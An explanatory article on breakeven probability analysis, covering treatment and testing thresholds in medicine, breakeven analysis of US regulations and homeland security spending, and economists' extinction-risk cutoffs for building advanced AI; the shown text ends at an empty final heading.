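# Breakeven probability and threshold analysis in decisions under uncertainty

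## How to calculate a breakeven probability: the medical case

A breakeven probability, or threshold probability, is the probability of an event at which two options are equally good. One option is better when the probability is higher than this, and the other is better when it is lower. Threshold analysis means solving for the breakeven probability, or for the equivalent value of a cost, benefit or other uncertain input, and then judging whether the evidence puts the true value above or below it. The method is useful when nobody knows exactly how likely an event is, because it is often easier to judge whether a probability is above 10% than to say what it is. Doctors have used it since the 1970s, regulators have their own version, and economists have recently applied it to the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. The medical version has the simplest algebra.

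A doctor has a patient who may have a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg. The tests are finished but some doubt remains, and the doctor must decide whether to treat the patient with anticoagulant drugs. The drugs will protect the patient if there is a clot, but if there isn't, they expose the patient to a risk of serious bleeding with no benefit.

### From expected utility to a threshold

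Two options and two possible states of the patient make four outcomes. Decision theory gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, and ranks the options by expected utility: the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. With p for the probability that the patient is ill:

Treat: p × U(treated, ill) + (1 − p) × U(treated, well)

Do not treat: p × U(untreated, ill) + (1 − p) × U(untreated, well)

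The benefit of treatment, B, is what an ill patient gains from it: U(treated, ill) − U(untreated, ill). The harm, H, is what a well patient loses by it: U(untreated, well) − U(treated, well). Subtracting the second line from the first shows that treating is better by pB − (1 − p)H. The options are equally good when that difference is zero, which happens at

p* = H / (H + B)

or, in odds,

p* / (1 − p*) = H / B

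If treatment helps people who have the disease nine times as much as it harms people who don't (B = 9, H = 1), the threshold is 1/10, or 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so both can be measured in deaths, years of life or money, as long as they use the same unit. If the benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. Most treatments worth having help more than they harm, so their thresholds are lower. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for clinicians, suggests that the threshold for giving antibiotics for pneumonia may be below 10%.

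*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) takes these definitions of B and H from a 1975 paper by the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, which brought the formula into medicine. Ill patients risk side effects too, so B is their net gain after subtracting those effects.

Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a commentary on the 1975 paper, trace the theory behind the formula to Bernoulli in the eighteenth century and to von Neumann and Morgenstern in the 1940s. They also list the medical model's assumptions: the patient either has one particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and the benefit and the harm are both finite. The usual case for maximising expected utility relies on repeated decisions. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* argues that doctors cannot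 be right every time, and so should adopt the strategy that produces the most good outcomes over a lifetime of decisions. This argument is more persuasive for a health service than for an individual patient, and Gouvernet and colleagues think it natural that the method has been accepted more readily for decisions about populations.

### The procedure, step by step

Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, works through the thrombosis case with numbers.

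1. Name the options. The doctor can give anticoagulants or withhold them.
2. Choose the unknown. Here it is the probability that the patient has a clot. It could be any other input: regulators, for instance, often solve for the size of a benefit that nobody has managed to quantify.
3. Value the outcomes in one unit. Habbema uses short-term deaths. A patient with a clot has a 10% chance of dying without treatment and 2% with it; a patient without a clot has a 1% chance of fatal bleeding if treated and none otherwise. So B = 8 and H = 1.
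4. Solve. The threshold is 1/9, or 11%.
5. Vary the other inputs. If the doctor is sure only that the ratio of benefit to harm lies between 15 to 1 and 5 to 1, the threshold lies between 1/16 and 1/6, which is roughly 6% to 17%. (Habbema rounds the upper end down to 16%.)
6. Compare with the evidence. A patient whose chance of a clot is 30% should have the drug on any of these assumptions, and a patient at 3% should not. At 10% the calculation settles little, and considerations other than short-term death have to decide.

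The second step deserves more thought than it usually gets, because the best unknown to solve for is the one people disagree about. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes a patient with chronic pancreatitis, a painful inflammation of the pancreas, and a life expectancy of 20 years. The patient judged 20 years in pain to be worth 12 years without it. An operation would relieve the pain in 60% of patients and kill 5%. The surgeons were reluctant to operate because of the risk of death. The physicians calculated 16.8 expected healthy years with surgery and 12 without, and the surgeons agreed to operate.

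The figure of 16.8 applies to patients who survive the operation; including the 5% who die lowers it to 16.0. The dispute was over the death rate, but the chapter does not calculate the breakeven rate. Surgery breaks even when the survival rate multiplied by 16.8 equals 12, which corresponds to an operative death rate of 29%. Whether the true rate was 5% or 10% therefore could not have changed the choice.

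The stakes are often harder to estimate than the probability. In *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) argue that this is why so few clinicians use the 1975 formula. They instead take p as given and solve for the ratio of B to H at which treatment breaks even, which is (1 − p)/p. In their example, a healthy 35-year-old woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and her chance of developing symptoms is about 6%. Antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat is at least about 16 times as bad as treating needlessly. Nixon and colleagues cannot quantify the harm of antibiotic resistance or a week of side effects, but they are fairly confident that the ratio is far below 16, so they recommend waiting. This method gives the same boundary as the 1975 formula, but for some patients it is easier to judge whether the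 ratio exceeds a given value than to estimate B and H.

### Adding a test

So far the doctor has had no further test available. If there is one, the doctor has a third option, which is to test first and decide based on the result. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out when that option is best.

Let TP be the true-positive rate, the share of ill patients whom the test flags. Let FP be the false-positive rate, the share of well patients whom it flags wrongly. R is the risk or cost of the test itself, in the same units as B and H. Measured against doing nothing, the three options are worth:

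Withhold treatment: 0

Treat at once: pB − (1 − p)H

Test, and treat if positive: p × TP × B − (1 − p) × FP × H − R

Böttcher and Felder (2025) point out in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote down most of that last line in 1884, for the profit from tornado forecasts. His version had no R, and he did not consider places where tornadoes are so common that people should take precautions without a forecast.

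The testing threshold is the probability at which testing and withholding are equally good. Setting the third line equal to zero and collecting the terms in p gives

testing threshold = (FP × H + R) / (FP × H + TP × B)

The test-treatment threshold is the probability at which testing and treating at once are equally good. Compared with treating everybody, the test spares a share (1 − FP) of well patients a needless treatment, and it denies treatment to the share (1 − TP) of ill patients whom it misses. The balance is (1 − p)(1 − FP)H − R = p(1 − TP)B, and so

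test-treatment threshold = ((1 − FP) × H − R) / ((1 − FP) × H + (1 − TP) × B)

Below the testing threshold the doctor should do nothing, above the test-treatment threshold the doctor should treat without testing, and in between the doctor should test. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, reaches the same formulas from expected costs. (Readers who use that handout should follow its algebra, since the geometric version of the testing threshold has a misprint in the denominator.)

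To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose B is still 9 and H is still 1, and a test has TP = 0.9, FP = 0.2 and R = 0.05. The testing threshold is 0.25/8.3, or about 3%, and the test-treatment threshold is 0.75/1.7, or about 44%. The doctor should therefore test before deciding whether to treat when the probability of disease is between about 3% and 44%, instead of relying on the single 10% threshold that applies when no test is available.

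The width of the testing zone depends heavily on the test's risk, R. If the test carried no risk, the zone would run from 2.4% to 47%. Böttcher and Felder show that a test is worth most to a patient who is exactly at the treatment threshold, where its value before subtracting its risk is p* × (TP − FP) × B. In the example, this value is 0.63, so a test with a risk above 0.63 would not be worth giving to anyone. Habbema gives a real example of a test with a wide zone, venography, which is an X-ray of the veins with injected dye. Habbema treats it as perfectly accurate and assumes that it kills 0.2% of patients. If treatment has a benefit of 8 and a harm of 1, a doctor should order venography for any probability of a clot between 2.5% and 80%.

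Doctors' answers to questionnaires are similarly sensitive to R. An earlier American study found that doctors seeing patients in the office would test for influenza above a probability of 5% and treat above 55%. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* asked doctors about remote consultations instead, and found a higher testing threshold and a similar treatment threshold. The testing threshold was probably higher because learning more meant bringing the patient in for an appointment.

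A test can also be accurate and cheap but useless for the decision. Its result affects that decision only by changing the probability of illness. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of illness after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is TP/FP for a positive result and (1 − TP)/(1 − FP) for a negative one. In the example, the ratios are 4.5 and 0.125, and the treatment threshold is still 10%.

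| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | What the doctor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 0.3% | Withhold treatment either way |
| 20% | 53% | 3% | Treat if positive, withhold if negative |
| 60% | 87% | 16% | Treat either way |

For the patients at 2% and 60%, neither test result would move the probability across the threshold. The doctor would make the same choice with or without the test, so testing would add only risk and expense. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives an example. A man with typical angina (chest pain brought on by exertion) has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start medical treatment at a probability well below 76%, so neither result would change their decision to treat.

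Crossing the threshold is necessary but not sufficient for a test to be worthwhile. At probabilities between 2.4% and 3% in the illustrative example, a positive result would lead the doctor to treat, but the expected gain is too small to outweigh R.

### Counting the same outcome twice

The formula requires that the utilities, including the value of going untreated, do not change with the probability p. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that a large class of clinical decisions violates this condition, because doctors define the disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent.

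Their case is a patient who has already had a clot and has finished 6 or 12 months of treatment. Should the patient go on taking an anticoagulant, rivaroxaban, to prevent another? In the trial they draw on, 42 of 594 patients on placebo had a new clot (7.1%), against 8 of 602 on rivaroxaban (1.3%), a relative reduction of 81%. The drug raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. Count a bleed as exactly as bad as a clot, and the classic formula gives a threshold of 0.048 / (0.812 × 0.071), or 83%. (The denominator is H + B, since B is the clots avoided minus the bleeds caused.)

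A threshold of 83% is absurd if it means the chance of a new clot, because hardly any patient would qualify for the drug. The calculation counts the risk of a new clot twice, once as the probability of "disease" that the doctor is estimating and again in the benefit of treatment. Djulbegovic and colleagues correct this by defining the disease as the predisposition to clots, which the first clot has already established, so p = 1. The remaining unknown is the risk of a new clot without treatment. The drug is worth taking when that risk multiplied by 0.812 exceeds 0.048, which gives a threshold of 5.9%. The average patient in the placebo group had a risk of 7.1%, which is above the threshold.

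The two figures are related, since 83% of 7.1% is 5.9%. A doctor who was unsure whether a patient had a condition carrying a 7.1% risk of clots would need to be 83% sure that the patient had it. The mistake is to read that 83% as the breakeven probability of a clot. Anyone who applies the formula needs to decide first whether p is the chance of a dangerous condition or the chance of the damage itself.

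Even the corrected threshold varies a good deal with the patient's values. Most patients in the surveys that Djulbegovic and colleagues cite regard a bleed as about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. For patients who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, it is 0.3%. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that this range fits the risk bands in clinical guidelines fairly well. The comparison is loose because the guidelines give five-year risks, while the trial's patients took the drug for 6 to 12 months.

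### Do doctors behave this way?

The formula describes what a doctor should do, given the stakes. Several studies have examined what doctors actually decide, and on the whole they find that disease probability influences those decisions, along with other factors.

Plasencia, Alderman and colleagues (1992), in *A Method to Describe Physician Decision Thresholds*, studied 127 consecutive patients who completed a treadmill exercise test at two hospitals. They compared each patient's probability of coronary artery disease after the test with the physician's diagnosis, and fitted a curve to the share of physicians who called the disease possible or definite at each probability. A quarter did so at a probability of 24%, half at 54% and three-quarters at 82%. The curve rose gradually, whereas it would have jumped at a single point if all the physicians had shared one threshold. The estimates are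 rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 70% around the 54% figure.

A positive treadmill result and cigarette smoking were also independently associated with the diagnosis. The treadmill association is odd, because the probability was calculated after the test and should already have reflected its result. Perhaps the physicians gave the positive result extra weight, or the calculation missed something they could see. The type of hospital, the physician's seniority and the department made no difference. The study bears on treatment thresholds only indirectly, because physicians don't have to weigh B against H openly when making a diagnosis.

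In an experiment reported in *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written descriptions of patients who might have a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. The descriptions kept the probability of embolism at 50% and varied only the ratio of benefit to harm. All 41 participants chose to treat when the ratio was high, 40 when it was in the middle, and 16 (39%) when it was low. A second set of cases, about leukaemia, showed the same pattern. The participants therefore responded to the ratio in the direction the formula predicts.

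They did not respond by the right amount. In the low-ratio case, 25 of the 41 refused treatment, even though the study's own comparison implies that the expected-utility threshold was no higher than 50%, so the formula still favoured treatment. The instructions had already explained the rule and given a threshold for the middle case. A model that mixes the calculation with intuition and anticipated regret matched the choices better. The odds that a choice agreed with the mixed model were about 2.6 times the odds that it agreed with expected utility. (The paper prints this ratio as 1.75, but the confidence interval beside it, 1.67 to 4.08, corresponds to 2.6.) With 41 people and six invented cases, the study gives a reason to doubt that expected utility describes doctors' choices, but only weak support for any particular alternative.

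Guidelines reserve preventive anticoagulants for patients at high risk of a blood clot but don't define high risk. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, asked 214 doctors at the Cleveland Clinic what chance of a clot during a hospital stay they would consider high. The median answer was 5%. In a decision model, the threshold was 1% if society will pay $100,000 for a year of healthy life, and 0.3% if cost does not matter.

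The doctors' stated threshold also matches hospital practice poorly. In the records of 47,889 patients at ten of the system's hospitals, 61% received the drugs, although only about 3% had a predicted risk above 5.4%, the higher of the study's two estimates of the stated threshold. Decades of quality targets that favour prevention explain some of the gap, and the records are also several years older than the survey. Mittman and colleagues also infer a threshold of 1.25% from behaviour, defined as the predicted risk at which half of patients received treatment. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their data, because only 26% of patients were above that level, yet 61% received the drugs.

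*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* reports that there is no consensus on how to measure these thresholds, and notes that expected-utility calculations leave out harms that matter to doctors, such as regret and fear of retaliation. Doctors are also poor at estimating the probability they are supposed to compare with the threshold. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* attributes these errors to misunderstanding. It cites an experiment in which only 8% of estimates were right when doctors received the test's accuracy as sensitivity and specificity, compared with 73% when they received a graph.

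Nixon and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation for a survey in which 553 practitioners estimated disease probabilities far above the objective figures. They suppose that the practitioners knew the true probabilities but reported something like their readiness to act. On that assumption, the answers imply that missing a case is between 16 and 21 times as bad as treating needlessly, depending on the disease. The figure for pneumonia (15.8) is close to one that Nixon and colleagues derive from a separate study of doctors' attitudes (14.7). This shows that the explanation is possible but not that it is right, because the calculation assumes that the practitioners perceived the probabilities accurately. If it is right, a doctor who compares such an estimate with p* has weighed the stakes twice, once in the threshold and once in the probability, and will treat too often. Nixon and colleagues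 recommend that future surveys of doctors' probabilities also ask about their attitudes to the harms of each kind of error.

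## Breakeven analysis in regulation, when the benefit or the risk is unknown

Doctors can often find trial data on a drug's benefits and harms, but regulators usually have less evidence about the effects of a rule. An agency can use market prices to estimate the cost of equipment that a rule would make firms install, but dignity and a smaller chance of a financial crisis have no market price. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty*, examined all 106 major rules that US agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. The agencies had fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two, and for 47 they had put no figure on the benefits.

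When a rule's benefit is unknown, regulators often ask how large it would have to be to justify the rule's cost, and then whether the true benefit is likely to be that large. They call this breakeven analysis. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, gives many examples from US practice, which he knew from running the White House office that reviews federal regulations. One is a 2011 rule that restricted truck and bus drivers' use of hand-held phones, at a cost of $12.1 million a year. At the time, the Department of Transportation used $6 million as the value of a statistical life, which puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. (If 100,000 people would each pay $60 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $6 million to prevent one death on average.) The rule therefore had to prevent about two deaths a year to break even, and the department expected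 it to prevent more.

### When a rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost L and has a probability p of happening in any year. A rule costs C a year and removes a fraction e of that probability. The expected loss is pL a year without the rule and (1 − e)pL with it, so the rule saves epL. It breaks even when that saving equals C, which gives

p* = C / (eL)

This is the medical formula with H = C and B = eL − C, because society pays for the rule whether or not the catastrophe would have happened without it.

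For example, a rule that costs $100 million a year and removes a quarter of the chance of a $200 billion loss has a breakeven probability of 0.2% a year, or one such loss every 500 years. In the table, C and L stay the same and only e changes.

| Share of the risk that the rule removes (e) | Breakeven probability per year |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 50% |

If e is below 0.05%, the rule is not worth its cost even if the catastrophe is certain. Halving e doubles the threshold, as halving L does, so an agency cannot justify its rule only by showing that the danger is real and large.

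Regulators often know less about e than about any other input. Sunstein, in *The Real World of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, mentions climate change, financial meltdowns and terrorism as cases where regulators may be unable to say how much a particular rule contributes. Some agencies avoid separating e from p and solve for their product, C/L. The US Coast Guard did this for a rule on readers for port workers' identity cards. The rule would cost $26.5 million a year and an average attack about $3.5 billion, so the rule would break even if it prevented one attack every 131 years. This is a convenient way to state the threshold, but someone still has to judge whether card readers would prevent attacks that often.

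### The homeland security estimate

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, apply the formula to the increase in US domestic security spending since 11 September 2001. Their C is $75 billion a year, made up of $50 billion in federal spending, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion from state and local governments. They leave out private spending, airport delays and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, any of which would raise the threshold. They set e at 45%, which they regard as generous, and solve for the number of attacks that would have to succeed without the extra spending.

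| Loss per attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The failed Times Square bomb of 2010, if it had worked | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | The London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | About 1 a year |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal in New York | 1 every 30 years |

The spending would stop 45% of these attacks, or 750 of the 1,667 small ones. Actual terrorism was far below this level. In the years after 2001, Muslim extremists killed some 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones. Attacks may have been rare because the spending worked. Mueller and Stewart reply that even if every plot exposed in the United States since 2001 had succeeded, the number of deaths would have been far below the about 3,000 a year that they think would justify the effort.

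The nuclear case is harder to dismiss, because someone could reasonably fear one such attack in 30 years. Mueller and Stewart answer that anyone with that fear should want money spent specifically on preventing nuclear terrorism. In the formula, e is probably well below 45% against a nuclear bomb when the budget goes mostly to smaller threats.

The 45% figure also has a problem. Mueller and Stewart assume that older measures and public vigilance remove 50% of the risk, and that the new spending brings the total to 95%. If so, the new spending stops 45 of every 50 attacks that would get past the older defences, or 90%. Using 90% halves every figure in the last column, to 833 small attacks a year, or one attack on the scale of 2001 every 2.4 years. The conclusion about small attacks still holds by a wide margin. The threshold for a nuclear bomb falls to one every 60 years, and that conclusion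 depends more heavily on what the money buys.

### Inferring a probability from a budget

The same arithmetic can start from what people already pay to insure against a risk. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism insurance on a $303 million property was $9,541. Mueller and Stewart infer from this that insurers put the chance of an attack on such a property below 1 in 30,000 a year.

The American judge Richard Posner (not Eric Posner, Masur's co-author) applied this reasoning to governments in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He divides yearly spending against a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause, which gives the yearly probability the government is implicitly assuming. If the best estimate of the true probability is much higher, the government should spend more. In a talk reported by the magazine *Reason*, he considered a man-made plague that kills 100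 million Americans. He put the loss at $1 quadrillion, and federal spending on research to prevent it was $2 billion a year, so the implied probability was 1 in 500,000 a year. He thought the real chance was much higher.

Parson (2007), reviewing Posner's book in *The Big One*, finds the argument most persuasive for asteroids. The world was spending about $4 million a year on the threat. An asteroid two kilometres across might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss Posner values at $3 quadrillion. That spending implies an annual probability of such a strike of about 1 in 800 million, but the estimated probability is about 1 in 250,000. Because the two differ by a factor of about 3,000, moderate errors in the inputs do not matter.

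Parson's main objection is that the calculation leaves out how much risk the spending removes. Dividing C by L sets e at 1, which assumes that the present budget eliminates the risk. The right amount to spend is zero if no available measure can reduce the risk, however likely it is, and far less than the expected loss if a cheap measure would eliminate it. In Parson's intermediate case, each 1% increase in spending lowers the probability by a%, and the best budget is a × pL. If a is 0.1, a government that spends exactly this amount will appear, on Posner's calculation, to be acting on a probability that is a tenth of the true one.

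This can matter a lot when the gap is smaller, as with abrupt climate change. Posner's figures imply that the United States was spending as if the annual probability of a catastrophe were about 1 in 39,000. Parson adds spending on energy technology that Posner left out, moves the catastrophe a few decades into the future, and gets about 1 in 10,000. That is within the range suggested by surveys of experts, so the budget might have been about right.

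### Which side of the threshold

An analyst rarely needs a precise estimate if the whole plausible range lies on one side of the threshold. If the range includes the threshold, the calculation is not enough to make the decision, and the analyst needs better evidence or some way of weighting the values within the range.

Another of Posner's cases shows how an upper limit on a risk can settle a decision or leave it open. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York in 2000, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a particle that would convert the Earth into a small ball of exotic matter. On Posner's figures, the collider was worth $400 million before counting this risk, and a risk of 1 in 10 million a year would cost $500 million over its ten-year life. The breakeven probability is therefore about 1 in 12.5 million a year. A team at CERN, the European physics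 laboratory, calculated that the risk was at most 1 in 500 million. If that is right, the collider should run, because every value up to that limit is below the threshold. Brookhaven's team gave an upper limit of 1 in 500,000, which leaves the decision open because the true value could be on either side of the threshold.

Posner had also priced each life at only $50,000. Parson notes that a conventional value would make the loss 40 to 100 times larger, which lowers the breakeven probability to 1 in 500 million or less, and then CERN's limit does not settle the question either. (Later theoretical work strengthened the case that the disaster is impossible.)

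Sunstein's argument for breakeven analysis also relies mainly on bounds. An agency that cannot estimate the benefits of a rule costing $200 million may still be confident that they are worth at least that much, which is enough to justify the rule. If the agency has no direct evidence for a bound, Sunstein suggests comparing the benefit with something that already has an official dollar value. For example, the value of a statistical life can serve as an upper bound on the value of preventing most nonfatal injuries and illnesses.

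His leading example is a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars, chiefly to stop drivers from reversing over people. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million, but could quantify only $265 million to $396 million in benefits. It justified the rule by listing what it had not quantified: the victims are often small children, the driver is sometimes their parent, and cameras make parking easier. It did not ask how much these considerations would have to be worth for the rule's benefits to equal its costs.

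Sunstein takes the camera rule's shortfall to be roughly $200 million. Easier driving might be worth at least $30 a car, which comes to $180 million if six million cars would otherwise lack a camera. (His draft says 60,000 cars, which would give only $1.8 million.) Some research suggests that parents value a young child's life at $18 million, twice the standard figure at the time, and using the higher figure adds $45 million. The rule then roughly breaks even, before counting the anguish of parents who accidentally kill their own children.

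This is more informative than the department's list, but it depends heavily on the $30. With the $45 million included, the convenience of a camera has to be worth about $26 a car to close a gap of $200 million. The department's main estimates allow a gap as large as $355 million, which would require about $52 a car. Sunstein notes that a camera cost around $45 and that many buyers did not seem willing to pay for one, so $30 looks less like a safe minimum. He replies that people may not appreciate the cameras until they have used them. He may well be right, but the rule's plausible benefits still range from below the threshold to above it.

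The choice of unit can also make a threshold look easier to reach than it is. The Department of Justice calculated that one requirement for accessible toilets would break even if disabled people valued it at $2.20 a visit. Sunstein points out that someone who uses a toilet at work 600 times a year would have to value the requirement at more than $1,200 a year.

### Whether agencies can judge the bounds

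In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that agencies can supply reliable bounds. Agencies turn to breakeven analysis because they cannot make a good estimate, and Farber sees no reason to assume they will be better at judging the highest and lowest plausible values. Officials who have approved many similar projects without an accident tend to dismiss the possibility of one. Farber's examples of disasters that agencies failed to foresee include blowouts of deep-water oil wells and tsunamis flooding nuclear reactors.

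He also warns against asking only whether the benefit will probably exceed the threshold. Suppose a rule costs $100 million and has a 90% chance of producing a $50 million benefit and a 10% chance of producing a $1 billion benefit. The benefit will probably be less than the cost, but its expected value is $145 million, so the rule is worth adopting. Sunstein's method can handle this case because he allows bounds on the expected value as well as on the outcome, but it will give the wrong answer if officials exclude the unlikely $1 billion benefit from the start.

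Farber also objects to the comparisons, such as Sunstein's claim that it would be hard to value a modest improvement in water quality as highly as a human life. The official value of a life comes from the extra wages that workers demand for slightly riskier jobs, and a small improvement in a large body of water could easily be worth more than $9 million to a fishing fleet. Farber thinks surveying the public might be better than having officials compare such things by intuition. Sunstein distrusts those surveys, partly because the sums people offer hardly change with the size of the problem.

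The most basic objection to breakeven analysis is that it does not show whether the benefit reaches the threshold. In 2012 the Department of Justice issued standards to reduce rape in prisons, at a cost of $468.5 million a year. It calculated that the standards would break even if they reduced the number of victims by 1,671 a year, less than 1% of the total. Sunstein approves of the calculation, but says that the department should have explained why it expected the standards to achieve that reduction. Several commentators argued that standards that passed so easily should be stricter, but the department refused to tighten them. Farber thinks breakeven analysis made it easier to refuse, because it presented the choice as one between these standards and none, when agencies are supposed to look for the option with the greatest net benefit.

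Sunstein concedes that without bounds or useful comparisons, an agency that goes ahead with a rule is relying on a hunch. He still thinks breakeven analysis is worthwhile, because it commits the agency to a claim such as "this rule is justified if it prevents 1,671 cases", which critics can dispute and which can be tested against later evidence.

Masur and Posner argue that the agency should go further and state its best guess as a probability. They imagine a factory chemical that causes cancer in rats at huge doses and seems to give workers headaches. Nobody has studied its effects on people. Masks for the workers would cost $1 million. An economist who counts the benefit as zero because there is no data ignores what an experienced safety official has learned from decades of working with similar chemicals. Masur and Posner want the official to express that judgment as a number. The agency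 would then have to gather evidence after the rule took effect, revise the number, and keep its estimates consistent with those of other agencies.

A stated probability can be as wrong as a bound, and officials may choose one that suits the rule they already want. Requiring them to revise it gives some protection against this, if somebody enforces the requirement. The two proposals also work well together. If the masks would prevent one death should the chemical prove dangerous, and a statistical life is worth $9 million, the breakeven probability is 1 in 9, or 11%. The official does not have to decide between 30% and 60%, because the masks are justified at either, but a guess of 10% would be worth investigating further.

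### What US guidance requires

The official instructions are in Circular A-4, which the White House budget office issued in 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023, and an executive order of January 2025 directed the office to reinstate the 2003 text. Under that text, when a rule's unquantified benefits or costs are likely to be important, the agency should do a threshold analysis to find the point at which the rule's net benefit falls to zero, and should say which unquantified effects matter most and why. Farber points out that under the circular, the result is one aid to judgment, whereas Sunstein comes close to making it the deciding test.

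The circular also recommends looking for "switch points", the values of other uncertain inputs at which the net benefit changes sign or a different option becomes best. For rules with an economic effect of more than $1 billion a year, agencies must also carry out a formal analysis of the probabilities, and they may ask experts for estimates where data are missing.

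## How much extinction risk would make building advanced AI a bad choice

Posner's collider offered a modest benefit and a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. Advanced AI may offer a far larger benefit, and many researchers think the danger is far larger too. The simplest way to study this trade-off is to assume that humanity either builds the technology, accepting a one-time chance of extinction in return for large gains if people survive, or never builds it. Economists writing on AI call the breakeven probability for this choice the existential risk cutoff.

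In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a blog post of March 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an informal breakeven probability that he calls his "Faust parameter". This is the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he thought it might be as high as 2%. Some readers took this for his estimate of the danger, but a Faust parameter depends on what a person values rather than on what they expect to happen. His estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction was also about 2%. He favoured going ahead with extreme caution because he thought AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

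### A formula for the cutoff

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, replaces the gut feeling with a calculation. Let U(without AI) be the total value of the future if nobody builds the technology, and U(with AI) its value if somebody does and humanity survives. Extinction counts as zero. If the chance of extinction is δ, building is worth (1 − δ) × U(with AI), so the options are equally good at

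δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

The medical threshold formula also applies here, with "do not build" as the treatment. If AI would have been lethal, not building it preserves U(without AI), which is the benefit B. If AI would have been safe, not building it gives up U(with AI) − U(without AI), which is the harm H. The formula H / (H + B) then gives the same cutoff.

The two totals depend on how much people gain from becoming richer. Jones uses a standard utility function in which a year of life is worth

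ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption per person, with today's level set at 1, and γ is relative risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. The constant ū determines how much better it is to be alive than dead, and Jones chooses it to match the value of a statistical life. If that value is $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, a year of life is worth $250,000, about six times average consumption of $40,000. With γ = 2, matching this requires ū = 7. A year at today's consumption then has a utility of 7 − 1 = 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7.

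In Jones's main case, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, and 1% of people die each year either way. He also discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births, so each year counts about 2% less than the one before. Adding up all future years gives:

Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

With AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.33 = 341.67

The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.67, or 4.9%, where 325 is the value of the future without advanced AI and 341.67 is its value with advanced AI if humanity survives. Each value is 350, what the future would be worth if everybody lived at maximum utility from the start, minus what people lose by not being there yet. Faster growth can only shrink that loss. Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, the value would rise only to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1%.

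### The effect of risk aversion

Jones's results change far more with γ than with the size of the economic gain.

| Relative risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, without limit. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so total utility never exceeds a fixed limit. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any extinction risk short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1.

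In a simpler model in the same paper, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a constant annual risk of extinction for as long as people use it. Another year of use is worthwhile if the risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life, is less than the growth rate. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the breakeven risk is 10%/6, or 1.7% a year. At an actual risk of 2% a year, people should not start using AI. At 1% they should, but the threshold falls as they get richer, because a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and they should stop when it reaches 1%. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years and a 55-fold rise in consumption, by which time the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%. With γ at 2, it takes four and a half years, consumption rises by 57%, and the accumulated risk is 4%.

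People with different incomes should therefore reach different conclusions about the gamble, even if they agree on the probability of extinction. Jones makes this point without calculating the cutoffs, but they follow from his formula. With γ at 2, the cutoff is 10% for somebody who consumes half the US average, 4.9% for the average American and 2.4% for somebody who consumes twice the average. The people making the decision may also have atypical attitudes to risk. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest that the leaders of AI companies are probably less averse to risk than most people, judging by their business careers.

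### Why a similar model gives a much lower cutoff

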